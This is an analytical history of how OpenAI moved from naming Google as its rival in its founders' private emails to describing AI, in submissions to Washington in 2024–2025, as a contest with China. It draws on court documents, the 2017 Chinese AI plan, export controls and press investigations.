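# How OpenAI came to describe AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, 2024–2025

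## OpenAI, its rivals and two kinds of race

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is one of a small group of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Others include Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Its leaders have long held that it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. In early private emails, the founders worried about Google. When the company made its case to Washington in 2024 and 2025, it warned instead of authoritarian states, above all the People's Republic of China (PRC) and its governing Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A named rival is a competitor that a speaker gives as the reason their own side must get there first.

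### From nonprofit to data-centre builder

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit research company that did not need to earn a financial return. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They and other backers committed $1 billion, of which the company expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, named no competitor but wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

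By March 2019 OpenAI had revised its spending forecast. It now expected to need billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers, and it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. When it announced the deal, OpenAI described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, which is more ambitious than most definitions (OpenAI, 2019). Brockman also wrote that a product would be the obvious way to cover costs, but that building one would change the company's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. On 30 November 2022 it released a product, ChatGPT. *ChatGPT,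 the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) reports that the chatbot soon set records for growth.

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (OpenAI, 2023). He returned to the job before the end of the month. Altman and Taylor, the new chair, told staff that the new board would initially have three members, only one of whom had sat on the old one, and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer.

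By 2025 OpenAI was seeking far more money than before. On 21 January, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, its *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, five hundred times Microsoft's first investment in the company. It listed American leadership in AI as the first benefit, with national security soon after. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the initial equity funders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank is Japanese and MGX is based in Abu Dhabi, so a project justified on national grounds drew on a good deal of foreign capital. Late in 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The nonprofit, now a foundation, still oversees it and holds 26 percent of the shares, one percentage point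 less than Microsoft.

### Commercial and interstate competition

In the commercial race, frontier labs compete with one another for the best models, staff, customers and capital. OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft is an early example. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) described Microsoft's money as a war chest for use against well-funded rivals.

In the interstate race, governments compete for national advantage through AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States aimed to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. The following month the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the department had tied the new rules to that aim.

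One purchase can help in both races. A data centre in Texas adds to American computing power relative to China's and to OpenAI's relative to Google's. This makes a lab's motives hard to infer from its requests, since a lab that asks for help against China may also want help against its American rivals. Sometimes a company's commercial interests conflict with the national race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the whole race story, reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided". A chip seller loses customers when its government restricts sales to a rival state.

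The rival a company names matters partly because it supplies the reason for speed. If nobody else were close to AGI, a lab worried about its dangers could go slowly. But if someone worse is close behind, the argument goes, going slowly only changes who ends up with the technology. This argument needs four things to be true: that somebody will build AGI fairly soon, that the rival could plausibly be first, that the rival's victory would be worse than the company's, and that the help the company requests would change the result. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Proof that a Chinese model is good, for instance, bears on the second but not the fourth.

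The choice of rival also determines whom to ask for help. Someone who fears Google can seek money from donors and investors and recruit researchers, while someone who fears the PRC has reason to go to the US government, because only a government can restrict chip exports or override US state laws. The choice also affects how a race can be avoided. In 2019 OpenAI repeated a promise from its charter to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritise. A company can make that offer to another company but cannot merge with a rival state, and only governments can make the nearest equivalent, an international agreement.

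### China's 2017 plan and the year 2030

OpenAI's texts for Washington return repeatedly to one date. It comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The full English text, DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), contains three steps:

| By | Overall level of Chinese AI | Target for the core AI industry |
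|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion RMB |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion RMB |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB |

The last figure was worth about $150 billion at the time. The document acknowledged that China lagged developed countries in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

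The State Council did not name the United States in these objectives or speak of overtaking anyone. OpenAI's paraphrases are sharper. In March 2025 Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs and the author of record for its response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote of a CCP "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Lehane, 2025). That October he wrote of the PRC's "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI by 2030" (Lehane, 2025). The reading has some basis. A country that starts behind can only lead by passing whoever is in front, and the plan elsewhere describes AI as a new focus of international competition and calls for a "first-mover advantage". Still, OpenAI presented a target for national development, with figures for industrial output, as an intention to overtake one particular country.

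The March sentence also conflates two goals. Lehane described American companies as approaching AGI and the CCP as aiming to overtake them by 2030, so a reader could easily conclude that China had set a date for AGI. The three steps China set out in 2017 cover research, industry, law, and uses such as manufacturing, medicine and defence, but not AGI. Transformer reports that AGI does not appear in China's later AI+ Initiative either. The five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a cautious line about exploring paths towards it. Several heads of Chinese AI companies have said that they want to build AGI, so the ambition exists in China, but the 2030 goal is poor evidence for it.

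Observers debated from the beginning how much weight the plan deserves, even on its own terms. Its translators wrote in DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* that it was full of vague and grandiose ambitions, which they considered typical of such documents, but that it also contained real signals. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target. The plan gives companies the leading role in choosing technologies, and also includes a passage on the socialist system's power to concentrate resources.

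Because of this mixture, three descriptions of a Chinese company should be distinguished. A state-controlled company takes direction from a government, and a state-subsidized company receives money from one. Any company in China is subject to Chinese law, which may require it to hand over data whether or not officials direct or fund its work.

Some Americans saw the plan as the start of a technological contest. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2019), the RAND researchers Ish, Lohn and Curriden looked for signs of one in abstracts from Scopus, a database of scholarly papers. American output on AI topics had grown by about 11 percent a year since the 1960s. Chinese output grew by about 34 percent a year until it matched American output around 2008, after which its growth slowed to about 7 percent. The researchers found nothing that clearly corresponded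 to the start of a rivalry, and judged that the two research communities were closely linked and developed without regard to relations between their governments. Their data leave out papers not written in English and stop in 2018, a year after the plan, so they show very little about its effects.

### The export controls of October 2022

Export controls restrict the sale of goods or technology to certain countries. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department applied them to the hardware used to build advanced AI. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips. American law covers many of these chips, and the machines that make them, even when they are produced abroad.

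The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the measures. Sellers now needed a licence to send certain high-performance chips to China, to send items for use in Chinese supercomputers, or to supply Chinese factories making chips beyond set thresholds, such as logic chips with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for factories owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to support production at certain Chinese plants. The measures took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October.

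The release gives military and political reasons: weapons, faster battlefield decisions and surveillance of Chinese citizens. It does not mention AGI. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, cited the 2030 goal more mildly than OpenAI later did, saying that China sought to become "a world leader". The release came out less than eight weeks before ChatGPT. The American government was by then openly in a race between states, and OpenAI later addressed an audience that already thought in those terms.

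Controls on chips do not stop finished models from spreading. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them can run it. A thief can copy the weights like any other file. A developer can also publish them for anyone to download, which makes them open weights. A competitor without the weights can still train its own model on the original's outputs, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the original's abilities. OpenAI's warnings about China cover theft, open weights and distillation as well as chips.

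### What a submission is

OpenAI made much of its case against China in submissions, which are written answers to a government's request for public comment. On 6 February 2025 the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of OSTP in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Anyone could submit one reply of up to 15 pages by 15 March. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. Replies were not binding, and the notice set no standard of evidence for them.

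The White House (2025) announced in April that OSTP had published the comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, counts 10,068 and says they do not represent the government's views. OpenAI's reply is 15 pages long. Google and Anthropic also replied, as Just Security notes, so commercial rivals were advising the same government on a race between countries.

A submission is therefore advocacy, addressed to officials who can grant what it asks for. The notice also gave OpenAI good reason to talk about national rivalry, whatever its executives said to one another in private, because it invited ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Lehane opened the company's reply by quoting the president's order to that effect. He then set out what OpenAI calls democratic AI, as opposed to authoritarian AI. The company defines democratic AI as AI that the United States and its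 partners build on principles such as free competition, freedom for developers and users, and limits on governments' use of AI to control their citizens.

### The episodes in order

- **2015–2018:** the founders' emails about Google.
- **2017:** Altman's reported claims to US officials about a Chinese AGI programme.
- **2023–2024:** a breach at OpenAI and the dispute over Chinese espionage.
- **25 July 2024:** Altman's op-ed in the *Washington Post* on democratic and authoritarian AI.
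- **13 March 2025:** OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, including its charge that the Chinese company DeepSeek is state-controlled.
- **2025:** OpenAI's partnerships with foreign governments and its open-weight models.
- **27 October 2025:** a further submission to OSTP, on energy and industry.

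## Google as the rival in OpenAI's founding emails, 2015–2018

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup incubator he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the researchers would get startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court documents.

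The Manhattan Project was an odd comparison for Altman to choose. The US government started it out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, while Altman was proposing a private lab whose feared competitor was Google, another Californian company. His email mentioned the government only as a regulator, whose rules the lab would obey and support.

### How the emails became public

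Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in 2024 sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI released the first few emails on 5 March 2024, in a post saying it would ask the court to dismiss Musk's claims (OpenAI, 2024), and a much longer set that December, under the heading "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit" (OpenAI, 2024). Court filings added others, including Altman's email of May 2015, and more exhibits came out during the jury trial in Oakland, California, which began in late April 2026. By then the case had brought to light thousands of pages of internal documents, according to TechCentral's *Greg Brockman's diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026).

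Musk and OpenAI both chose what to publish in order to win a lawsuit. Musk wanted to show that his co-founders had promised him a charity, and OpenAI wanted to show that he had himself asked for a for-profit company under his control. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused him of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal and printed longer extracts.

OpenAI also made cuts, two of which hide the rival. In November 2015 Musk warned that a $100 million budget would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". OpenAI quoted this line in the body of its March 2024 post but ended the quotation at "hopeless". In a December 2018 email, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* gives the name from the court documents as "Demis". OpenAI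 blacked out many names in these emails, so it may not have singled this one out.

### Fear of DeepMind, 2015–2016

Demis Hassabis founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and continued to run it. OpenAI's founders more or less equated him with Google's AI effort. In a November 2015 email, Musk suggested naming the new lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The email is among the exhibits in techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

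On 11 December 2015, the morning of the public launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would try to kill OpenAI by making "massive counteroffers" to everyone there the next day. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later said each person got a $100,000 raise on top of an initial offer of $175,000. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organisations they knew well.

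Musk's best-known remark about DeepMind also came in a discussion of pay. In February 2016 Brockman asked how far to go in bidding for researchers whom Google and Facebook also wanted. Musk answered that they should do whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not say what he based this description on. A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was probably above 10 percent, or soon would be, though it might not pass 50 percent within two or three years.

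Hassabis had safety objections too. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly, as OpenAI was then promising to do, was "actually very dangerous", according to digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever conceded part of the point, writing that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and that "open" meant everyone would benefit from the results. Musk agreed. The two labs were closer on openness than the rhetoric about their rivalry suggests.

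### The "AGI dictatorship" letter of September 2017

By 2017 the founders saw the contest with Google largely as a matter of computing power. In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought new custom chips might bring OpenAI almost level with Google. This would cost more than the founders expected donors to give, so they spent August and September negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

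On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long letter with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they reminded Musk of his own fear: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They concluded that it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

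This is the clearest statement in the emails of the founders' fear that one person would control AGI. "Dictatorship" usually describes states, but here it refers to the power that either of two businessmen, Hassabis or Musk, might gain. If the objection to Hassabis is that a single man would command AGI, it matters little which of them that man is, or whether he currently means well. Beating Google would not by itself meet this objection, because control would also have to be shared.

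The two men had doubts about Altman as well. They asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it connected to his "political goals". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay. Altman answered the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

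### Musk's case for Tesla, 2018

In June 2017 Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, away to Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google was heading for irrelevance.

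Karpathy then turned to funding. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, not counting computing, while its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $20 billion in net income. He argued that a lab that could not keep up but went on publishing might even be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it at larger scale. The only way he could see to raise enough money within a decade was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow" and fund the research with income from self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the argument with his endorsement, adding that even Tesla had only a small, though nonzero, chance of being a counterweight to Google.

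Karpathy's figures are good evidence that OpenAI needed far more money, but they do little to show that Tesla was the right partner. He dismissed Apple and Amazon in a single sentence, citing "incompatible company DNA", and Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year. Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there, so both had an interest in the conclusion. Google's strength was real, but it was also a convenient argument for the partnership with Tesla that Musk wanted.

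Brockman replied the same evening that OpenAI should expand by itself and keep the "moral high ground", which for him included giving governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice" and telling people that OpenAI took a "better red than dead" view. This was a Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. Brockman explained that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race to AGI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

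In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, urged him to find a way to "slow Demis down", because she thought a good future was very unlikely otherwise. Musk doubted he could. He left OpenAI's board that month, saying he would build a competitor to Google inside Tesla. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%."

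### One exchange about China

In the founders' emails that OpenAI's posts and the main court filings made public, only one exchange is about China. On 21 July 2017, the day after the State Council released its AI plan, Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about it to Brockman and Sutskever. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed "100%" and set out a path for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then from 2018 a for-profit company that also made hardware, and eventually a "government project", with question marks for the date.

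Musk presented China here as a thief and did not suggest that a Chinese lab might reach AGI first. He also called the risk of theft "another" reason for a change that he and Brockman had discussed eight days earlier, when Musk said that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. Still, Brockman was willing to imagine the state taking over the project as a last step, and he wrote this in answer to a message about China.

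Two months later Sutskever and Brockman did not mention China in their letter about dictatorship, and neither did Musk when he argued for Tesla. These omissions are suggestive but not conclusive, because a long blacked-out passage follows Brockman's three steps and could contain more about China. The lawyers also had little reason to look for emails about foreign states, since the lawsuit was about control, money and the nonprofit. Altman, who is not on the July exchange, reportedly made claims to US officials about a Chinese AGI programme in 2017 as well.

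In December 2024, OpenAI used this exchange as evidence that Musk had favoured a for-profit company. It introduced the whole collection of emails with the sentence "It is critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI," although nobody had written anything like that in the emails themselves.

### The founders' argument in steps

Nobody set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the emails, it runs roughly like this:

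1. Somebody will build AGI, whether or not any one group holds back.
2. If nobody else makes a serious attempt, Google will probably be first.
3. AGI under the control of one company or one person would be a disaster, or at least a grave danger.
4. A new lab could get there before Google, or be strong enough to balance it, without itself concentrating control.
5. So the founders should build such a lab, and quickly.

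Altman gave no argument in his email for the claim that AI is unstoppable. The founders had much better evidence that Google was ahead, based on its chips, papers, money and researchers. They relied mostly on Musk's impressions of Hassabis and Google's co-founder Larry Page for their view that a Google victory would be bad. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes OpenAI's founding as largely an attempt to beat Google and Hassabis to AGI, but also reports that Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. However, the objection in the September 2017 letter applies to anyone who holds the position, even someone with good intentions.

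The fourth step is the weakest because it combines two plans that do not fit together well. In June 2015 Altman wanted to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with a group of five, including himself and Musk, deciding the unclear cases. That plan requires OpenAI to win, and everything then depends on the winners. Brockman told a fact checker in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which requires several labs at the same level, so OpenAI would not have to win. An undated private note in the court documents contains the phrase "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first" ("brain" is presumably Google Brain), and a few lines later adds that being "the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer attributes the note to Altman, though it reads more like Brockman's journal.

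In July 2026 Musk said that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and that founding it had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk now has his own AI lab in that race, so he is not a neutral judge of who started it.

### What OpenAI told the public

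Brockman and Sutskever named neither a company nor a state as a rival in the launch statement of December 2015, but the drafts came a little closer. On 8 December Musk wrote that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated", and Altman that it should not be "in the hands of the few". OpenAI published only the positive half of the thought, that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in the wording that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced on launch day. (On the company's website the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely".)

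Brockman had explained the approach to Musk in November. He wanted the announcement to appeal above all to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, and the lab to enter the field "as a neutral group", so that people would talk about humanity winning rather than any particular company. Some of those researchers worked for Google, so attacking the company would have been bad for recruiting. It would also have fit poorly with the statement's promise to collaborate freely with other institutions.

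In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI again named no rival. It restated its worry about concentration in general terms, committing to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also first made the promise it repeated in 2019, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

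In 2018, DeepMind was the project most likely to meet that trigger, at least by the founders' own estimates. The private emails suggest Musk would not have considered it value-aligned, and Sutskever and Brockman had said they shared his fear of Hassabis. OpenAI would make that judgment itself, case by case, so the promise was less binding than it appears. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

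From the start, OpenAI's founders often discussed Google as a rival in private, but in public they described a danger that anyone might pose, including OpenAI.

### What witnesses said in 2026

Musk testified on 28 April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of an insult from Page in 2015. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and when Musk worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In a September 2025 deposition, Musk said his friendship with Page ended when he recruited Sutskever, whom Page and Hassabis had tried hard to keep at Google.

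Brockman also described Google as the central concern, but he attributed the preoccupation to Musk. He testified that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years and was "very consistent and fixated". The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil.

Each man's account helped his side. Musk's made him look like a guardian of humanity, while OpenAI's lawyers, who told the jury that he was suing out of "sour grapes", had a strong incentive to make him look obsessive. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the judge's remark that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but it did not rule on why anyone founded OpenAI. Both men agreed that Google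 was the rival, and their emails from the time support this.

It is harder to say how much Altman himself shared this fear. He and Musk had spent weeks discussing the danger of large companies, especially Google, controlling AI, and his first email went to Musk, a billionaire who could pay for an alternative. An argument against Google was the one most likely to persuade him. Altman's alarm about the counteroffers suggests that he took DeepMind seriously as a competitor for staff. It is weaker evidence that he expected a dictatorship, a word that comes from Sutskever and Brockman in these emails.

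## The reported 2017 claims about a Chinese AGI programme

In the summer of 2017, Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. In those same months, he and his co-founders were writing to one another about Google. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the warning in a long investigation of Altman, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. According to the same article, OpenAI's leaders also discussed selling AGI to rival governments, including China's.

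Farrow and Marantz included the China episodes as examples of a pattern, because their New Yorker investigation is about whether people can trust Altman (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). They worked on it for more than a year, and Farrow said in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that they had talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi found the article mostly fair but thought it leaned towards making things look suspicious.

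### "I've heard things"

When the officials asked Altman for evidence of the Chinese project, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at later meetings, according to the article passage thezvi quotes. He promised to send proof to an official, but none arrived.

One official investigated the claim and concluded that it was unfounded. "It was just being used as a sales pitch," the official told the magazine, which did not name its source. Some coverage overstated this. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that the official had concluded that Altman made it all up, and Kanchwala (2026) attributed the finding to intelligence agencies in general in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. One anonymous official's conclusion is weaker evidence than an agency's assessment would be.

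Altman replied that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. In that reply, he disputed the wording but did not deny that the meetings took place or that he asked for money. So it is fairly safe to believe that he told officials something alarming about China and could not back it up, although the quoted passage cites no memo or transcript of the meetings.

The claim was probably false. One official's search cannot rule out a secret programme, but American intelligence services were much better placed to detect one than Altman, who then ran a startup incubator in California. If he did have a source, they were the right people to tell. thezvi considers the claim false however Altman worded it.

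It is much harder to show that Altman knew the claim was false. Someone bluffing might say "I've heard things", but so might someone repeating a rumour. A rumour could have grown from the AI plan that China's State Council published on 20 July that year. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the plan "aspirational". The plan alarmed Musk, so it might have alarmed Altman too. But its targets did not include AGI, and turning it into a Manhattan Project was a great exaggeration. The magazine dates the first meeting only to the summer, so Altman may also have first made the claim before the plan came out.

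The request for money fits OpenAI's circumstances at the time. The founders wanted more computing power than donors were likely to pay for, and the path Brockman sketched in July ended in a "government project". Washington was an obvious place to seek billions of dollars, but nobody has shown that Altman's meetings were part of that path.

In 2015 Altman proposed describing his own lab as a "Manhattan Project for AI". Two years later he reportedly applied the phrase to China's efforts, which suggested to an American official what the response should be. Kanchwala reports that Altman adapted the comparison to his listeners, stressing urgency and national competition to government officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety.

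### The countries plan

In the autumn of 2017 OpenAI had a new policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer hired by Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Hedley gave the leadership a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race. One possibility was a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

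Brockman then reportedly proposed that OpenAI raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by getting them to bid. People at the company came to call this the "countries plan". Landymore gives Hedley's summary of the reasoning: "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, told the magazine that Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to fund OpenAI. If only one pays, it may get ahead and be the only one with AGI, so each has a reason to pay whatever the other does. But if both pay, neither gains on the other, and both are worse off than if neither had paid, because their money has gone to OpenAI. Clark said the scheme "implicitly makes not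 giving us funding kind of dangerous".

Hedley was appalled. He said that the premise amounted to asking what would happen if they sold the most destructive technology ever invented to Putin, and that the executives did not dispute this. A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting remembered thinking that it was insane. Executives nevertheless discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. They gave it up later that month, after several employees had talked about quitting. (Landymore has the plan lasting for months, but "later that month" is the magazine's own wording, in the passage thezvi quotes.)

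Hedley thinks the prospect of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a great-power war. This is a critic's guess about Altman's reasons, though the order of events is consistent with it.

### Three accounts of the same idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had fired a few months earlier, described the plan on a podcast in June 2024, before the *New Yorker* reported it. *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel's transcript of the podcast, includes the claim. In March 2026 Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published another version, which the Greek outlet To Vima carried.

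| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | *Wall Street Journal*, March 2026 | *New Yorker*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | The United States, China and Russia | The nuclear powers on the UN Security Council | World powers, including China and Russia |
| Method | A bidding war | Selling AGI to governments | Playing them off against one another, perhaps with a bidding war |
| How far it went | The leadership "laid out a plan" | People discussed it briefly | Executives grew keener and spoke to a potential donor |
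| Basis | What several people had told him | Interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and with people close to their leaders | Interviews and documents from the time |

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that his version was hearsay. He said he had not heard the story during his time at OpenAI and had not seen the memo that supposedly set out the plan. He was also arguing for a coalition of democracies to develop AGI, and he brought up the bidding war while criticising American companies that sought Gulf money while warning that the Gulf states would otherwise turn to China. He found something "eerily familiar" in that warning. His account shows that the story was circulating almost two years before the *New Yorker* printed it, but it is not independent confirmation, because his sources may have later talked to the magazine's reporters.

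OpenAI told Business Insider at the time that it shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he described its work. Al-Sibai quoted this statement in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. The statement does not mention the alleged bidding war. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI about that allegation separately, but the article contains no answer.

The two 2026 accounts agree that Brockman raised the idea in response to a presentation about cooperation, and that China was among the governments he had in mind. They differ on what the idea was for. In the *Journal*'s version, Amodei asked which governments would be buying, and Brockman named the Security Council's nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) "so as not to destabilize the world order". Presumably he thought that if all five had AGI, none could dominate the others. This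 resembles his earlier argument for having many AI agents of about equal ability.

In a bidding war, by contrast, each government pays because it fears being left without AGI. Brockman may have had both ideas at once, using balance to justify the plan and fear to raise the money, or people may remember the discussions differently. The balance argument did not persuade Amodei. According to To Vima, he thought selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and he considered leaving.

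### The replies from OpenAI and Brockman

OpenAI called the *New Yorker*'s description of the plan "ridiculous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that, according to OpenAI, people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas about frameworks that might encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman says he was not serious. In the WNYC Studios interview, Farrow said OpenAI had described the plan as one of many ideas it considered for a time. Marantz said one of the company's defences had been that it was talking about giving the technology away rather than selling it.

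These replies do not fit together well. If Brockman was not serious, he was not working on a framework for international cooperation either. Giving AGI away would raise no money, but both the *Journal* and the *New Yorker* describe Brockman's idea as a way to raise money. The replies do overlap with the allegations on one point, that people at OpenAI talked about how AGI might go to several governments. The company disputes how seriously they took the idea and what they wanted from it.

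The reporters have the better evidence on how serious the plan was. They cite documents from the time as well as interviews, and two former employees describe the plan under their own names. Staff also threatened to resign over it, which suggests they did not think it was a joke. thezvi also judged the reporting well documented and the plan rather serious. The best reason for caution is that some of the witnesses now work at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers. Clark is its head of policy and Amodei is its chief executive. To Vima reports that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. A story in which OpenAI nearly sold AGI to Russia helps Anthropic, so Clark and Amodei have a motive to tell it and perhaps to exaggerate it, but that motive does not account for the documents.

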